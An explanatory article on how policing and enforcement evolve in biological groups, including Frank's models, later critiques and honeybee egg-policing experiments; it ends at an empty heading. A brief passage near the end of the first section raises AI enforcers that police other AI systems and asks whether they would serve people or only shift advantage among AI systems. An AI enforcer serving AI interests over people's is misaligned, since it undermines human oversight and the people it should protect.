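# How policing evolves in biological collectives, when it serves the group, and what that implies for AI enforcers

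## What are policing and repression of competition?

In evolutionary biology, policing is the suppression of selfish behaviour in a group by other members of the group. The standard example is the honeybee. The queen lays nearly all of a colony's eggs, but workers can lay eggs too. Workers do not mate, so their eggs are unfertilised and develop into males. Other workers usually find these eggs and eat them.

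A worker bee whose eggs survive passes on more of her genes than a worker who lays none, so selection within the colony favours laying. But if every worker laid, few would be left to forage, nurse or guard. Selection among the members of a group can therefore favour behaviour that ruins the group. Genes in a genome and cells in a body also live in collectives, which are groups of replicating units whose members depend on the success of the whole but can also compete within it. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) calls this conflict the universal tension of sociality.

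### Selection at two levels

Natural selection makes a variant commoner when its carriers leave more descendants than others do. In a population divided into groups, that can happen in two ways: some members out-reproduce their neighbours, and some groups out-produce other groups. The theorist Steven Frank describes what is perhaps the simplest model of the conflict between the two in an interview, Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019). Each member has a competitiveness *z* between 0 and 1, and the group's average is *Z*. Competition wastes resources, so the group's output is proportional to 1 − *Z*. Each member's share of that output depends on how its own competitiveness compares with the average, which gives it a fitness of

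*w* = (*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*).

In a group of ten members that all have *z* = 0.2, each has a fitness of 0.8, and the group's total is 8. If one member doubles its competitiveness to 0.4, the group's total falls to 7.8, but that member's fitness rises to about 1.42, while each of the other nine falls to about 0.71. The more competitive variant therefore spreads. Once all ten members have *z* = 0.4, each has a fitness of only 0.6, yet the first member to raise *z* to 0.6 would still gain, with a fitness of about 0.83. Selection between groups favors less competition, since groups at *z* = 0.2 produce 8 units for every 6 from groups at *z* = 0.4. Frank calls the decline within groups a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on shared resources. How far it goes depends partly on how fast evolution runs within groups relative to evolution between them, and the faster it runs within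 groups, the more damage internal competition can do.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

An individual gains less from competing against its neighbours when they carry the same genes. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a given gene. It is 1 between the cells of a clone, 0.5 between parent and offspring in most animals, 0.5 on average between full siblings and 0.25 between half-siblings. In bees, ants and wasps, males grow from unfertilised eggs and have a single set of chromosomes, so a father gives every daughter the same genes. Full sisters are therefore related by 0.75, but a female is related to her brothers by only 0.25, which still gives an average of 0.5 over both sexes.

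Because relatives share genes, an individual can pass on its own genes by helping them breed. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) calls what an individual gains through its own offspring direct fitness and what it gains through relatives indirect fitness. Inclusive fitness is the sum of the two. If an insect's relatedness to its offspring and to its full siblings is 0.5, raising two offspring gives it a direct fitness of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and adding four full siblings to its mother's brood by helping gives it an indirect fitness of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Its inclusive fitness is therefore 3.

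Hamilton's rule, from W. D. Hamilton's work of 1964, turns this accounting into a condition. For an insect that could either stay and help its mother or leave and breed, Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes it as

*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings that the helper rears and *c* the number of offspring that it gives up. Suppose a helper forgoes two offspring and rears three extra siblings. If they are full siblings, the left side is 1.5 and the right side 1, and selection favours helping. If they are half-siblings, the left side drops to 0.75 and selection favours leaving; the helper would have to rear more than four of them to come out ahead. Textbooks more often print the rule as *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has, *c* the number that the actor loses,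 and *r* the relatedness between the two. Kin selection is the name for the process by which traits spread through their effects on relatives.

### Policing, punishment and enforcement

Kin selection can produce self-restraint, where a member competes less than it could because the neighbours it would harm carry its genes. Where self-restraint fails, a group may still hold together through repression of competition, which covers anything that stops members gaining at each other's expense. Policing is one form of repression. Another is removing the opportunity to compete, as fair meiosis does. In meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an equal chance of transmission, whatever it does.

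Punishment has a narrower technical meaning than its everyday one. The 2019 review *Punishment* adopts a definition that Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker gave in 1995. A partner cheats, which lowers the victim's payoff; the victim accepts a temporary loss to lower the cheat's payoff; and the cheat then cooperates more with the punisher, which repays the loss. Punishment in this sense benefits the punisher only if the cheat's behaviour later changes. Egg-eating by bees does not depend on such a change, because the egg is gone whether or not its mother lays again. Frank makes a similar distinction, reserving "punishment" for acts that bring the punisher no immediate benefit. Usage varies, however. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, a 2011 paper on how animals break up fights, treats policing as impartial intervention in other animals' conflicts and notes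 that much work classifies policing as punishment.

In partner choice, an individual leaves a cheat for another partner instead of changing what the cheat does. A reef fish does this when it stops visiting a cleaner fish that bites its flesh as well as eating its parasites.

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, call all these mechanisms enforcement. They define enforcement as any action that has evolved at least partly because it reduces selfishness among the partners in a cooperative alliance. If workers eat each other's eggs only to make room for their own, the egg-eating does not count as enforcement even if the colony benefits, because the benefit is a by-product.

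In their formal model, Ågren and colleagues add up the selfishness an individual experiences, weighting each partner's selfishness by how much the individual interacts with that partner. An animal that deals equally with two partners whose selfishness is 0.2 and 0.8 experiences 0.5. It can lower that figure to 0.26 by giving nine tenths of its dealings to the better partner, which is partner choice. It can also keep dealing with both equally but force the worse one down from 0.8 to 0.3, which lowers the figure to 0.25. Ågren and colleagues call this partner manipulation, and policing and punishment mostly belong under it. For example, workers of the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* physically hold down a nestmate that challenges the breeding female.

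Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, objected that this definition is too broad. As their opponents report the argument, enforcement ordinarily means manipulating others by force, to the actor's benefit and at the receiver's expense, and a theory of cooperation has to distinguish partners who cooperate because someone harms them from those who cooperate because someone rewards them. Ågren, Davies and Foster, in their *Reply to* this objection, answered that the everyday definition is so loose that it would cover predators and parasites. On harm and reward, they pointed to animals that manage their gut microbes. A host can feed the helpful strains or poison the unhelpful ones, and both methods can have exactly the same effect on which strains prosper.

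The example shows that the distinction is not always needed to predict how cooperation evolves. But harm and reward may burden the enforcer differently or fail in different ways, so the narrower word "policing" remains useful alongside the wider one for those questions.

### Families and alliances

Collectives of this kind arose in major transitions, in which separate replicators became parts of a new, larger individual. For example, one simple cell engulfed another and the pair became the complex cell of animals and plants, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies with distinct queens and workers. In 1997 David Queller divided the transitions into fraternal ones, which unite relatives, as in a body or an insect colony, and egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated partners, such as the host cell and the bacterium that became its mitochondria. *Evolutionary Connectionism* adds that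 relatives of like kind benefit mainly from scale, while unlike partners benefit mainly because each does things the other cannot.

The division matters for policing because Hamilton's rule has different implications in the two cases. A skin cell can give up reproduction altogether because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Hamilton's rule cannot favor such a sacrifice between unrelated partners, where *r* is zero. Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement is probably most critical in egalitarian alliances, although they also find it in families.

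Biologists still dispute how much conflict the fraternal transitions had to overcome. Jacobus Boomsma argued in a 2022 book that there was almost none at their origin. If a founding pair stays together for life, a young insect is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring (both 0.5), just as a cell in a clone is equally related to every other cell. On this view, worker policing elaborated a transition that had already happened. Bourke accepts the argument for multicellular bodies but rejects it for insect families. A young worker may be indifferent between rearing siblings and rearing offspring, but not about which female replaces the queen. She would be related to her own offspring by 0.5, but to a sister's offspring by only 0.25 (0.375 in bees, ants and wasps).

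In *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024) endorse Bourke's point that cells could cooperate smoothly to form bodies only because earlier conflicts, among genes and between the nucleus and organelles descended from bacteria, were already under control.

### From fair meiosis to a general theory

The idea that groups cohere by suppressing internal competition is older than evolutionary biology. Frank finds it in Adam Smith and credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with applying it to genes. Leigh pointed out in 1971 that under fair meiosis a gene cannot outcompete its partner, so it can leave more copies only if the whole organism leaves more offspring. In 1977 he likened the genome to a parliament that stops "cabals of a few" from gaining by harming the whole. Meiosis was then the only convincing example, which was not enough to establish a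 general principle.

Richard Alexander argued in books of 1979 and 1987 that human societies have rules that even out the chances to reproduce, such as socially imposed monogamy, and that these rules kept young men from fighting each other and made the group stronger against its rivals. Leo Buss proposed in 1987 that animals set their reproductive cells apart early in development to stop lineages of cells from competing for a place among them. John Maynard Smith disagreed, replying in 1988 that an animal grows from one cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically and self-restraint should be enough. But he also stated the general rule that each time a higher-level individual evolved, something had to suppress the disruptive effects of selection among its parts.

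There was still no model of how selection could favour suppressing competition. Frank came to the problem through parasites. Parasites in the same host share a resource that they can ruin by competing, and he wanted to know how such a group could hold together when its members were not close kin. His 1995 model gave each individual two traits, one for competing with neighbours and one for repressing competition in the group. By 2003 he ranked repression of competition alongside kin selection as the second major force in the evolution of cooperation. The two forces are not entirely separate. As Ågren and colleagues note, enforcement itself has to evolve, and it does so because it benefits the enforcer or the enforcer's relatives.

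### When policing serves the group

Policing can evolve without benefiting the group. Suppose a colony raises 100 males, 30 of them the sons of workers. If workers begin to eat each other's eggs and the queen's sons take those 30 places, the colony still raises 100 males, and policing has only moved reproduction from the workers to the queen. Now suppose the workers who can no longer breed spend more effort on foraging, and the colony raises 120 males. Policing serves the group's interest only in this second case, because it increases what the colony produces.

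Frank models the two cases separately, and they correspond to rival explanations of egg-eating in insects. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, a 2004 study, calls these the relatedness hypothesis and the efficiency hypothesis. Under the first, workers police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Under the second, they police because egg-laying workers harm the colony. Both can be true of the same colony. Bourke's definition of conflict resolution also uses group output, since it measures the harm from conflict as lost group productivity. Police can gain by policing and still be aligned with the group in this sense, as long as the group's output rises too.

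The same question applies to AI enforcers, meaning AI systems whose task is to detect, restrain or remove other AI systems that threaten people. They might protect the people they are supposed to serve, or they might merely shift advantage from some AI systems to others. Those people would not be part of the population that does the policing.

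## When does it pay an individual to police others?

Policing takes time and energy and can end in injury. The individual that polices bears these burdens alone, while every member of its group shares the benefit. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) presents a simple model in which selection still favours policing. Frank argues that self-restraint among relatives was not enough for more complex groups to evolve, and that members also had to enforce fair reproduction on one another. The model covers the case in which policing raises the group's output, for example by preventing overgrazing.

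### The model and its terms

The model's two traits are competitiveness, *z*, and policing effort, *a*. A bar over a letter marks the average for the individual's group, and that average includes the individual itself. The equation below first appeared in Frank's *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996), and he restated it in his 2003 review. An individual's fitness is

*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*].

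The first bracket is the vigour the individual has left after policing and competing. Each unit of policing uses up *c* of it, and each unit of competitiveness uses up *d*. The second bracket is the individual's share of the group's resources. Policing protects a fraction *ā* of those resources from competition, and members divide that fraction equally. They divide the rest according to relative competitiveness. The third bracket is the group's output, which falls as unrepressed competition, (1 − *ā*)*z̄*, rises.

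In a group with an average competitiveness of 0.5 and no policing, output is 0.5, and a member twice as competitive as the average takes two ordinary shares. If average policing is 0.4, output rises to 0.7 and the same member takes only 1.6 shares. Every member benefits from the higher output, including those that do no policing, but each member alone bears the cost of its own policing, *ca*.

### When policing spreads

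Suppose first that nobody polices and that competing costs nothing, so *a* and *d* are both zero. A variant that makes its carriers slightly more competitive wins them a larger share. But their relatives in the group tend to carry it too, so the group's average competitiveness rises by a fraction *r* of the carrier's own increase. That rise cancels part of the carrier's advantage and also lowers the group's output. For a small increase *e*, the carrier's share grows by a proportion (1 − *r*)*e*/*z*, while output shrinks by a proportion *re*/(1 − *z*). The two balance at

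*z*\* = 1 − *r*.

At that point, the group's output and each member's fitness both equal the relatedness, *r*. Groups with a relatedness of 0.25 settle at a competitiveness of 0.75 and produce a quarter of what they could, while groups with a relatedness of 0.9 settle at 0.1 and produce nine tenths.

Now let a rare mutant appear that polices with a small effort *a*. Because some of its group-mates carry the same gene, the group's average effort is *ra*. Unrepressed competition falls from 1 − *r* to (1 − *ra*)(1 − *r*), which raises output from *r* to *r* + *ra*(1 − *r*). In proportion to the starting level, that is a gain of (1 − *r*)*a*. The mutant pays a proportion *ca* of its vigour. Policing therefore spreads when 1 − *r* is greater than *c*, or

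*r* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. At *r* = 0.25, a mutant with a policing effort of 0.1 loses 2 per cent of its vigour, but its group's output rises from 0.25 to about 0.269. Its fitness is therefore 0.98 × 0.269, or about 0.263. This is higher than the 0.25 in an unpoliced group, so policing spreads. At *r* = 0.9, the same effort raises output only from 0.9 to 0.909. The mutant's fitness falls from 0.9 to about 0.891, so policing dies out.

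The threshold applies to mutations of small effect. A policer with the maximum effort of 1 loses a fifth of its vigour and spreads only if *r* is below 0.75.

Frank was surprised that low relatedness favours policing, since in most theories of cooperation high relatedness helps. His explanation is that close relatives already restrain themselves, so their groups do well without police, and an individual that gives up fitness to police them can improve little. Among distant relatives, competition is severe and everyone's fitness is low, so even a small improvement is worth the fitness a policer gives up. Once policing can spread in the model, selection drives it to 1, where it represses competition completely, as long as competing itself carries no penalty. If competing does carry a penalty, policing often settles at an intermediate level.

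### How *r* counts the individual itself

Relatedness in these equations, *r*, is an individual's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. Frank defines it as a slope. If an individual polices one unit more than the population average, *r* is how much more its group polices on average. An individual makes up 1/*n* of a group of *n*, so *r* is 1/*n* even if the members are unrelated. For ten unrelated members, it is 0.1. If the other nine are half-siblings, related to the individual by 0.25, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325.

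Frank stressed the point because readers had assumed that the theory needed groups of kin. A policer among strangers still gets its own share of the improvement. The definition also keeps the ratio *z*/*z̄* finite when average competitiveness is close to zero, because the individual is part of the average. In a group of ten where only one member competes, that member has ten times the average competitiveness and takes all ten shares.

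The condition *r* < 1 − *c* is easy to meet among strangers. In a random group of a hundred, *r* is 0.01, so policing should spread even if each unit of effort takes 98 per cent of a policer's vigour. That result looks suspicious, and later work traced it to how the model accounts for the vigour lost to policing.

### What if policing costs the same in good groups and bad?

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, pointed out that in Frank's model an individual loses less fitness by policing when selfishness dominates. This is because the model subtracts the vigour used for policing and multiplies the remainder by group output, which is lower in more selfish groups. An individual that uses a fifth of its vigour for policing loses 0.18 units of fitness in a group with an output of 0.9, but only 0.02 in a group with an output of 0.1.

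When El Mouden and colleagues dropped this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. A small change to Frank's arithmetic, though much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. If the policer loses a fixed amount of fitness, *ca*, whatever the state of its group, its gain is still *r*(1 − *r*)*a*, so policing spreads when *r*(1 − *r*) is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.2, that holds only when relatedness is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Policing still fails to spread at a relatedness of 0.9, because there is too little competition to repress, and it now also fails at 0.25, because too little of the improvement comes back to the policer. In a random group of a hundred, Frank's condition allowed policing to spread at almost any value of *c*, but *c* would now have to be below 0.01.

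The right version depends on what an animal of a given species loses by policing. If it gives up future reproduction, it may have little to lose in a collapsing group, and Frank's assumption is reasonable. The loss from an injury or from spending a fixed amount of energy is about the same in any group.

El Mouden and colleagues questioned a second assumption, that policing can repair all the damage from selfishness. In Frank's equation, complete policing restores output to 1 however competitive the members are. Real groups may not recover fully. If animals fight over food before others force a fair division, the division doesn't restore the lost time or heal the wounds. When policing could not repair all the damage, complete policing did not evolve in their model.

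They also looked at where the offspring of successful groups go. If relatives compete for the same few places, a group gains less from producing more offspring, and so does the policer that made the increase possible. Large groups and stronger competition among kin both worked against policing. Policing also persisted under conditions in which it could not have started, so finding it in a species today doesn't prove that it could evolve from nothing under present conditions. El Mouden and colleagues concluded that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought.

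### Following the genes

Frank's method finds the point at which selection no longer favors change, but not whether a population would get there or how long it would take. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, kept his fitness equation but modeled the genes explicitly. In their model, one gene with two variants affects competitiveness and another affects policing. Siblings compete and police within families, then the survivors from all families mix and mate at random. They compared families of full siblings (*r* = 0.5) with families of half-siblings (*r* = 0.25) and separated selection within families from selection among them.

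The long-run results match Frank's. Without policing, competitiveness settles at 0.5 among full siblings and 0.75 among half-siblings. In each case, policing can invade if its cost is below that same value.

The genetic model also shows that low relatedness favours policing only because it first makes competition worse, not in itself, as the theory is commonly read. At any given level of competition, higher relatedness favours policing. Selection within families always works against policing that lowers the police's own fitness, since their siblings benefit without that loss. Selection among families can favour it, and does so about twice as strongly among full siblings as among half-siblings, because police genes are spread less evenly across families of full siblings. In both models, a little policing spreads when *c*, which measures the fitness police lose, is less than *rz*/(1 − *z*).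 If competitiveness is 0.5, *c* must be below 0.5 for full siblings and below 0.25 for half-siblings. But half-siblings evolve a competitiveness of 0.75, which raises their limit on *c* to 0.75.

Brandvain and Wade concluded from this that policing evolves through kin selection, as altruism does, and is not an alternative to kin selection. They therefore thought it wrong to present policing as a new kind of explanation for alliances between species. Some of this disagreement is about how to account for the benefit of policing. Frank's *r* adds the policer's own share of the benefit to the share that goes to its relatives, and among strangers *r* consists entirely of the policer's own share. One biologist may call that individual advantage and another may call it selection among groups, even if they agree about what happens.

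Their finding about speed matters more for what to expect in nature. In the short run, populations often settled into stable mixtures of strong and weak competitors, and of police and "civilians" who did no policing. New mutations can dislodge such a mixture and move it towards Frank's end point, but they have to arise in a suitable order. A mutation for strong policing may disappear because competition is not yet fierce enough for it to benefit the individuals that carry it, and some sequences of mutations move the population further away. Brandvain and Wade estimated the waiting time as roughly one over the square of the mutation rate, which is ten billion generations for a mutation rate of one in 100,000. Few species last that long, and they expected species, and even populations of one species, to differ widely in how much they compete and police.

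Relatedness can also differ between genes in the same body. When a mother mates with several males, her offspring are more closely related through the genes they inherit from her than through those from their fathers. Some genes are active only when inherited from a particular parent. Brandvain and Wade predicted that in such broods the copies inherited from fathers would promote competition among siblings, and that the copies inherited from the mother would increase policing in response.

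### Who pays for the police?

The civilians in that model are second-order free-riders, who may cooperate in everything else but leave policing to others. In Frank's model, suppose ten strangers compete at the unpoliced level, 0.9, and one of them starts policing with an effort of 0.1. Policing reduces an individual's fitness by 20% per unit of effort, so the policer loses 2%. The group's output rises from 0.1 to 0.109. The policer ends up with a fitness of about 0.107, less than the 0.109 of each of its nine neighbours. Policing still spreads, because 0.107 is more than the 0.1 that individuals get in groups without police.

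This solution works only if repression improves the group immediately. Often it does not, and a punisher that is unlikely to meet the cheat again will not benefit if the cheat reforms, either. Frank built a second model for these cases, in which the punishment is ostracism.

The model has two periods. In the first, each individual acts selfishly with probability *z* and otherwise cooperates, and everyone's payoff is proportional to the amount of cooperation in the group. Cooperating reduces an individual's fitness by a fraction *d* (here *d* is the cost of cooperating, not of competing). Cooperators can also help expel selfish members, at a cost that rises with their effort and with the number of selfish members. A selfish individual is expelled with probability *A* = (1 − *z̄*)*ā*, the proportion of cooperators multiplied by their average policing effort. Those who remain play again in the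 second period, when the group's selfishness has fallen to (1 − *A*)*z̄*. If 80 per cent of the group act selfishly and cooperators police with an effort of 0.5, the group expels one selfish member in ten. Selfishness falls to 0.72, and the payoff to those who remain rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

Policing starts to spread in this model when

*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*),

where *K* is the weight of the second period relative to the first. Suppose the two periods count equally and cooperating costs half of an individual's fitness. Ten strangers, with *r* at 0.1, will then evolve ostracism at any cost below 0.8. At *r* = 0.4 the limit is 0.2, and from 0.5 upwards ostracism cannot begin at all. A longer future makes policing easier to start, since a large *K* means more time in which to enjoy the improved group. So does a high cost of cooperating, which leaves more selfish individuals to expel.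 As in the first model, relatedness returns more of the benefit to the policer but also leaves less selfishness to remove, and the second effect is the stronger.

Frank claimed only that this partly overcomes the problem. Policing can begin to spread even when, in a group of strangers, the individual that polices gets back only 1/*n* of the benefit. But a cooperator that never helps to expel anyone still does better than its policing neighbours. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010) describes two separate difficulties. The first is how punishers can become established among defectors, and the second is how to stop second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish, from drifting into a society that punishers have already made cooperative. The paper compares punishment by individuals with punishment funded from a common pool.

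Other theorists have changed who benefits from punishment or how much each punisher loses by punishing. In *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans*, Gardner and West (2004) found that punishment is favoured mainly when individuals who punish receive more cooperation than those who do not. That happens if, for example, others behave better towards a partner who is likely to punish them. The benefit then goes to the punisher rather than to free-riders. Relatedness was not crucial, and the direct effect of raising it was to disfavour punishment.

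Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, began by observing that people often punish free-riders together, and do so when the cooperation this sustains is worth the effort. Earlier models had left out this coordination. When punishers coordinate, punishment can spread even if they are rare at first, which is when punishing alone would be most burdensome. Unequal strength can also lower the burden, because a strong individual loses a smaller share of its fitness for the same effort.

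### From molecules to flowers

Frank meant his model to apply to all kinds of groups. Ågren and colleagues noted the criticism that its assumptions made policing especially likely, and built six models, each for a different kind of alliance. They chose mostly simple or early systems to find out whether enforcement could matter at the origin of cooperation as well as later. They first left enforcement out, and selfishness evolved and damaged the alliance in every model. Then they let enforcement evolve at a cost *C*, whose exact meaning varies between models.

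| Alliance | Selfish behaviour | Enforcement | Enforcement starts to spread when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules in an early cell | Some molecules make extra copies of themselves | Molecules block the catalyst needed for extra copying | *C* is below 1 |
| Bacteria living inside early complex cells | After two sex cells fuse, bacteria from one kill those from the other | A gene in the nucleus disables one sex cell's bacteria | *C* is below 1 and killing is common |
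| Cells in a simple animal | Mutant cells multiply as cancers | Cancerous cells destroy themselves | The expected number of cancerous mutations per body exceeds *C* |
| Animals that breed in groups | Members fight for a larger share of reproduction | Members punish the fighters | *C* is below 1 − *ρ*(1 + *pz*) |
| A squid and its luminous bacteria | Bacteria save energy by staying dark | The squid harms dark bacteria | The risk of predation from dark bacteria exceeds *C* |
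| Plants and pollinators | Insects bite through flowers for nectar and carry no pollen | The plant toughens its flowers | The ratio of robberies to proper visits exceeds *C* |

Enforcement evolved in all six models over a wide range of conditions, but it was rarer or weaker when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. This result is stronger than a single general model could give, because the six differ in who enforces, who benefits and whether the parties are related. However, all six assume that a workable method of enforcement is available, and Ågren and colleagues expect less cooperation to evolve where there isn't one.

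The model of early cells isolates how a shared fate affects the evolution of enforcement. It changes Frank's model in one way, by making effort spent on enforcement reduce a molecule's ability to copy itself selfishly. The condition for enforcement to spread then no longer depends on relatedness. Ågren and colleagues also tested a version in which enforcement still affected how the molecules shared out the copying but no longer made the cell more productive. In that version, enforcement could spread only if relatedness were greater than 1, which is impossible. Enforcement can therefore spread in the first version because the molecules share the benefit of a more productive cell, even though they still compete within it.

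Among animals that breed in groups, the harm that punishment does to its target becomes important, because a punisher whose targets are relatives damages copies of its own genes. In the table, *ρ* is an individual's relatedness to the other members, *p* the harm that punishment does and *z* the level of selfishness before enforcement. In Frank's original model, policing can spread in a group of ten half-siblings when the enforcer's fitness loss is as high as 0.675. If punishment does harm at the level that Ågren and colleagues used for illustration (*p* = 1), the limit falls to about 0.58. For full siblings it falls from 0.45 to about 0.28. Partial enforcement can be stable when this harm is included, whereas Frank's original model leads to either full enforcement or none.

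The cancer model depends mainly on body size. Every cell division carries a small risk of a cancerous mutation, so larger animals tend to get more of these mutations. Ågren and colleagues guessed that the rate in early animals was about one in nine million divisions. At that rate, self-destruction by cancerous cells becomes important in bodies of millions of cells. The true rate in early animals is unknown, and a different rate would change the body size at which self-destruction becomes important.

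Plants never completely stop nectar robbers. Biting into a flower benefits an insect as long as it takes less time and energy than visiting the flower normally, and a tougher flower removes that advantage. But a plant that toughens its flowers produces fewer of them, so toughening benefits the plant only while there are robbers to keep out. The model often reaches an equilibrium in which much robbing continues, and biologists do find robbers and pollinators visiting the same plants.

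In the squid, the same problem can make enforcement rise and fall. Its bacteria give off light that is thought to hide its shadow from predators at night. Each generation of squid picks up new bacteria from the sea, so the strains inside a squid are mostly unrelated, and without enforcement dark strains would take over. Once enforcement has made nearly all the bacteria luminous, a squid that harms dark ones loses some fitness by doing so and gains almost nothing. Selection then weakens enforcement, dark bacteria return, and enforcement becomes beneficial again. A steady supply of new dark strains, from mutation or from the surrounding water, can stop these swings by keeping enforcement useful.

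## Why do honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs?

Male honeybees develop from unfertilised eggs and females from fertilised ones, a system called haplodiploidy, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. The males in her colony may therefore be her brothers (the queen's sons), her own sons, or her nephews (other workers' sons).

### Brothers, sons and nephews

A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that he carries a copy of a gene picked at random from her. For her own son the chance is 1/2, because she puts half of her genes into each egg. For a brother it is 1/4, because the gene has a 1/2 chance of having come from the queen, and if it did, the queen had a 1/2 chance of putting the same copy into the brother's egg. If the gene came from the worker's father, the brother cannot have inherited it, because he has no father.

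For a nephew, the answer depends on how many males the queen mated with. Half the time the worker's gene came from the queen. The nephew's mother then has it with a chance of 1/2 and passes it on with a chance of 1/2, which contributes 1/8. The other half of the time the gene came from the worker's father. If the queen has *n* mates that father equal numbers of daughters, the nephew's mother has the same father with a chance of 1/*n*. A male gives all his daughters the same genes, so she then certainly carries the gene, and she passes it on half the time. That contributes 1/2 × 1/*n* × 1/2, and the total is

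*r*(nephew) = 1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

| Effective number of mates (*n*) | Own son | Brother | Nephew | Males a worker should favour after her own sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Other workers' sons |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | The queen's sons |

The number is called "effective" because mates rarely father equal shares. If one male fathers 80 per cent of the daughters and a second male fathers the rest, two random daughters share a father 68 per cent of the time, so the two males count as about 1.5 mates.

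Frank's coefficients for the same relatives are twice as large: 1/2 for a brother and 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) for a nephew. They measure the chance that the worker carries a given gene of the male's, rather than the reverse. Doubling both figures does not change which male she should favour.

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. When the queen has had ten mates, a worker's relatedness to a brother is on average 0.10 higher than to another worker's son, so selection favours eating other workers' eggs. But her relatedness to her own son is 0.25 higher than to a brother, so selection also favours laying. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* notes that a queen is related to her sons by 1/2 and to her workers' sons by only 1/4, which gives her a reason to police however often she mates.

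### Testing the workers

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They moved male eggs laid by queens and by workers into colonies with a queen. The bees discriminated strongly against the workers' eggs, and fewer than one in 100 of them developed. Once eggs had hatched, however, the bees accepted the larvae whether the mother was a worker or a queen.

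An experiment of this kind doesn't show whether workers lay eggs in an ordinary colony, because a scientist supplies the eggs. In 1993 Ratnieks looked for worker-laid eggs by putting empty drone comb, which has the larger cells in which males grow, above a mesh that the queen could not pass. Daily inspections found about one egg for every 16,000 cells. Other workers removed 85 per cent of these eggs within a day, and only 2 per cent hatched. When Ratnieks dissected workers, about one in 10,000 had a fully developed egg in her body.

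The mesh left some doubt, because it may have kept the queen's chemical signals from reaching the upper part of the hive. Visscher (*Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, 1996) therefore let queens and workers move freely and used a genetic marker to identify who had laid each egg. He chose four colonies whose queens had an uncommon form of one enzyme. Most of their workers had inherited that form from the queen and a different form from their fathers. For its first day, an egg contains only its mother's enzyme, so a worker must have laid any egg with the fathers' form.

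Visscher collected nearly 2,000 eggs from drone comb. Among eggs up to two hours old, 8 out of 413 could not have been the queen's, compared with 4 out of 1,549 among those he left overnight, for up to 16 hours. After he corrected for workers whose enzyme matched the queen's, workers' eggs made up 2.75 per cent of the two-hour collections and 0.29 per cent of the overnight ones, so they were evidently disappearing fast.

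To find out how fast bees remove workers' eggs, Visscher set some among the queen's eggs in a comb and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The bees removed about 2.6 per cent of the remaining workers' eggs each minute, or half in 27 minutes. At that rate, an egg laid at a random moment in a two-hour interval has a 31 per cent chance of surviving until the end of it. So if workers had laid 2.75 per cent of the eggs present at the inspection, they had laid about 9 per cent of the eggs originally there. The overnight eggs gave an estimate of about 7 per cent. Visscher's best estimate was 7.4 per cent, although anything from 4 to 14 per cent would have fitted his data.

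Only about one in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son. The share can rise to 6 per cent during swarming and 2 per cent afterwards, but even then workers account for only a small part of the colony's reproduction. If the bees kept removing eggs at their initial rate, virtually no worker's egg would last the three days to hatching. Eggs that survive the first hours must therefore become more acceptable, perhaps because a chemical difference on their surface fades.

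A laying worker can produce perhaps five to ten eggs a day, so Visscher calculated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of workers could account for all the worker-laid eggs. Policing may itself explain why so few workers try to lay, as a later section discusses.

### Mistakes

The queen lays roughly 93 of every 100 male eggs, so even a small error rate could do a lot of damage. If workers destroyed all seven worker-laid eggs and a tenth of the queen's by mistake, they would destroy more of the queen's eggs than of the workers'. Workers did destroy many queen-laid eggs in several experiments that moved eggs, but Kärcher and Ratnieks later found that workers kill few of the queen's eggs by mistake. Handling may explain part of the difference, since moving eggs with forceps makes them less likely to hatch and could also make workers less likely to accept them.

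A lost egg is also easy to replace. A queen can lay 1,500 eggs a day, and the colony has not yet used any food to raise a larva. The same mistake would be more serious later in development, and bees seem to stop discriminating before then.

Workers also attack nestmates whose ovaries are active, but policing adults is harder than policing eggs. In *Policing of adult honey bees with activated ovaries is error prone*, Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd tested how accurately workers choose their targets. They put marked day-old workers into parts of a hive without a queen, where between 10 and 40 per cent developed active ovaries within two weeks. They then removed the screens separating these workers from the rest of the colony, recorded every attack for three hours and dissected the marked bees. The bees attacked ordinary workers with active ovaries more often than those without in only three of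 six colonies. An egg's surface seems to give workers a more reliable cue than anything they can detect on the bee that laid it.

### Does relatedness predict policing in other species?

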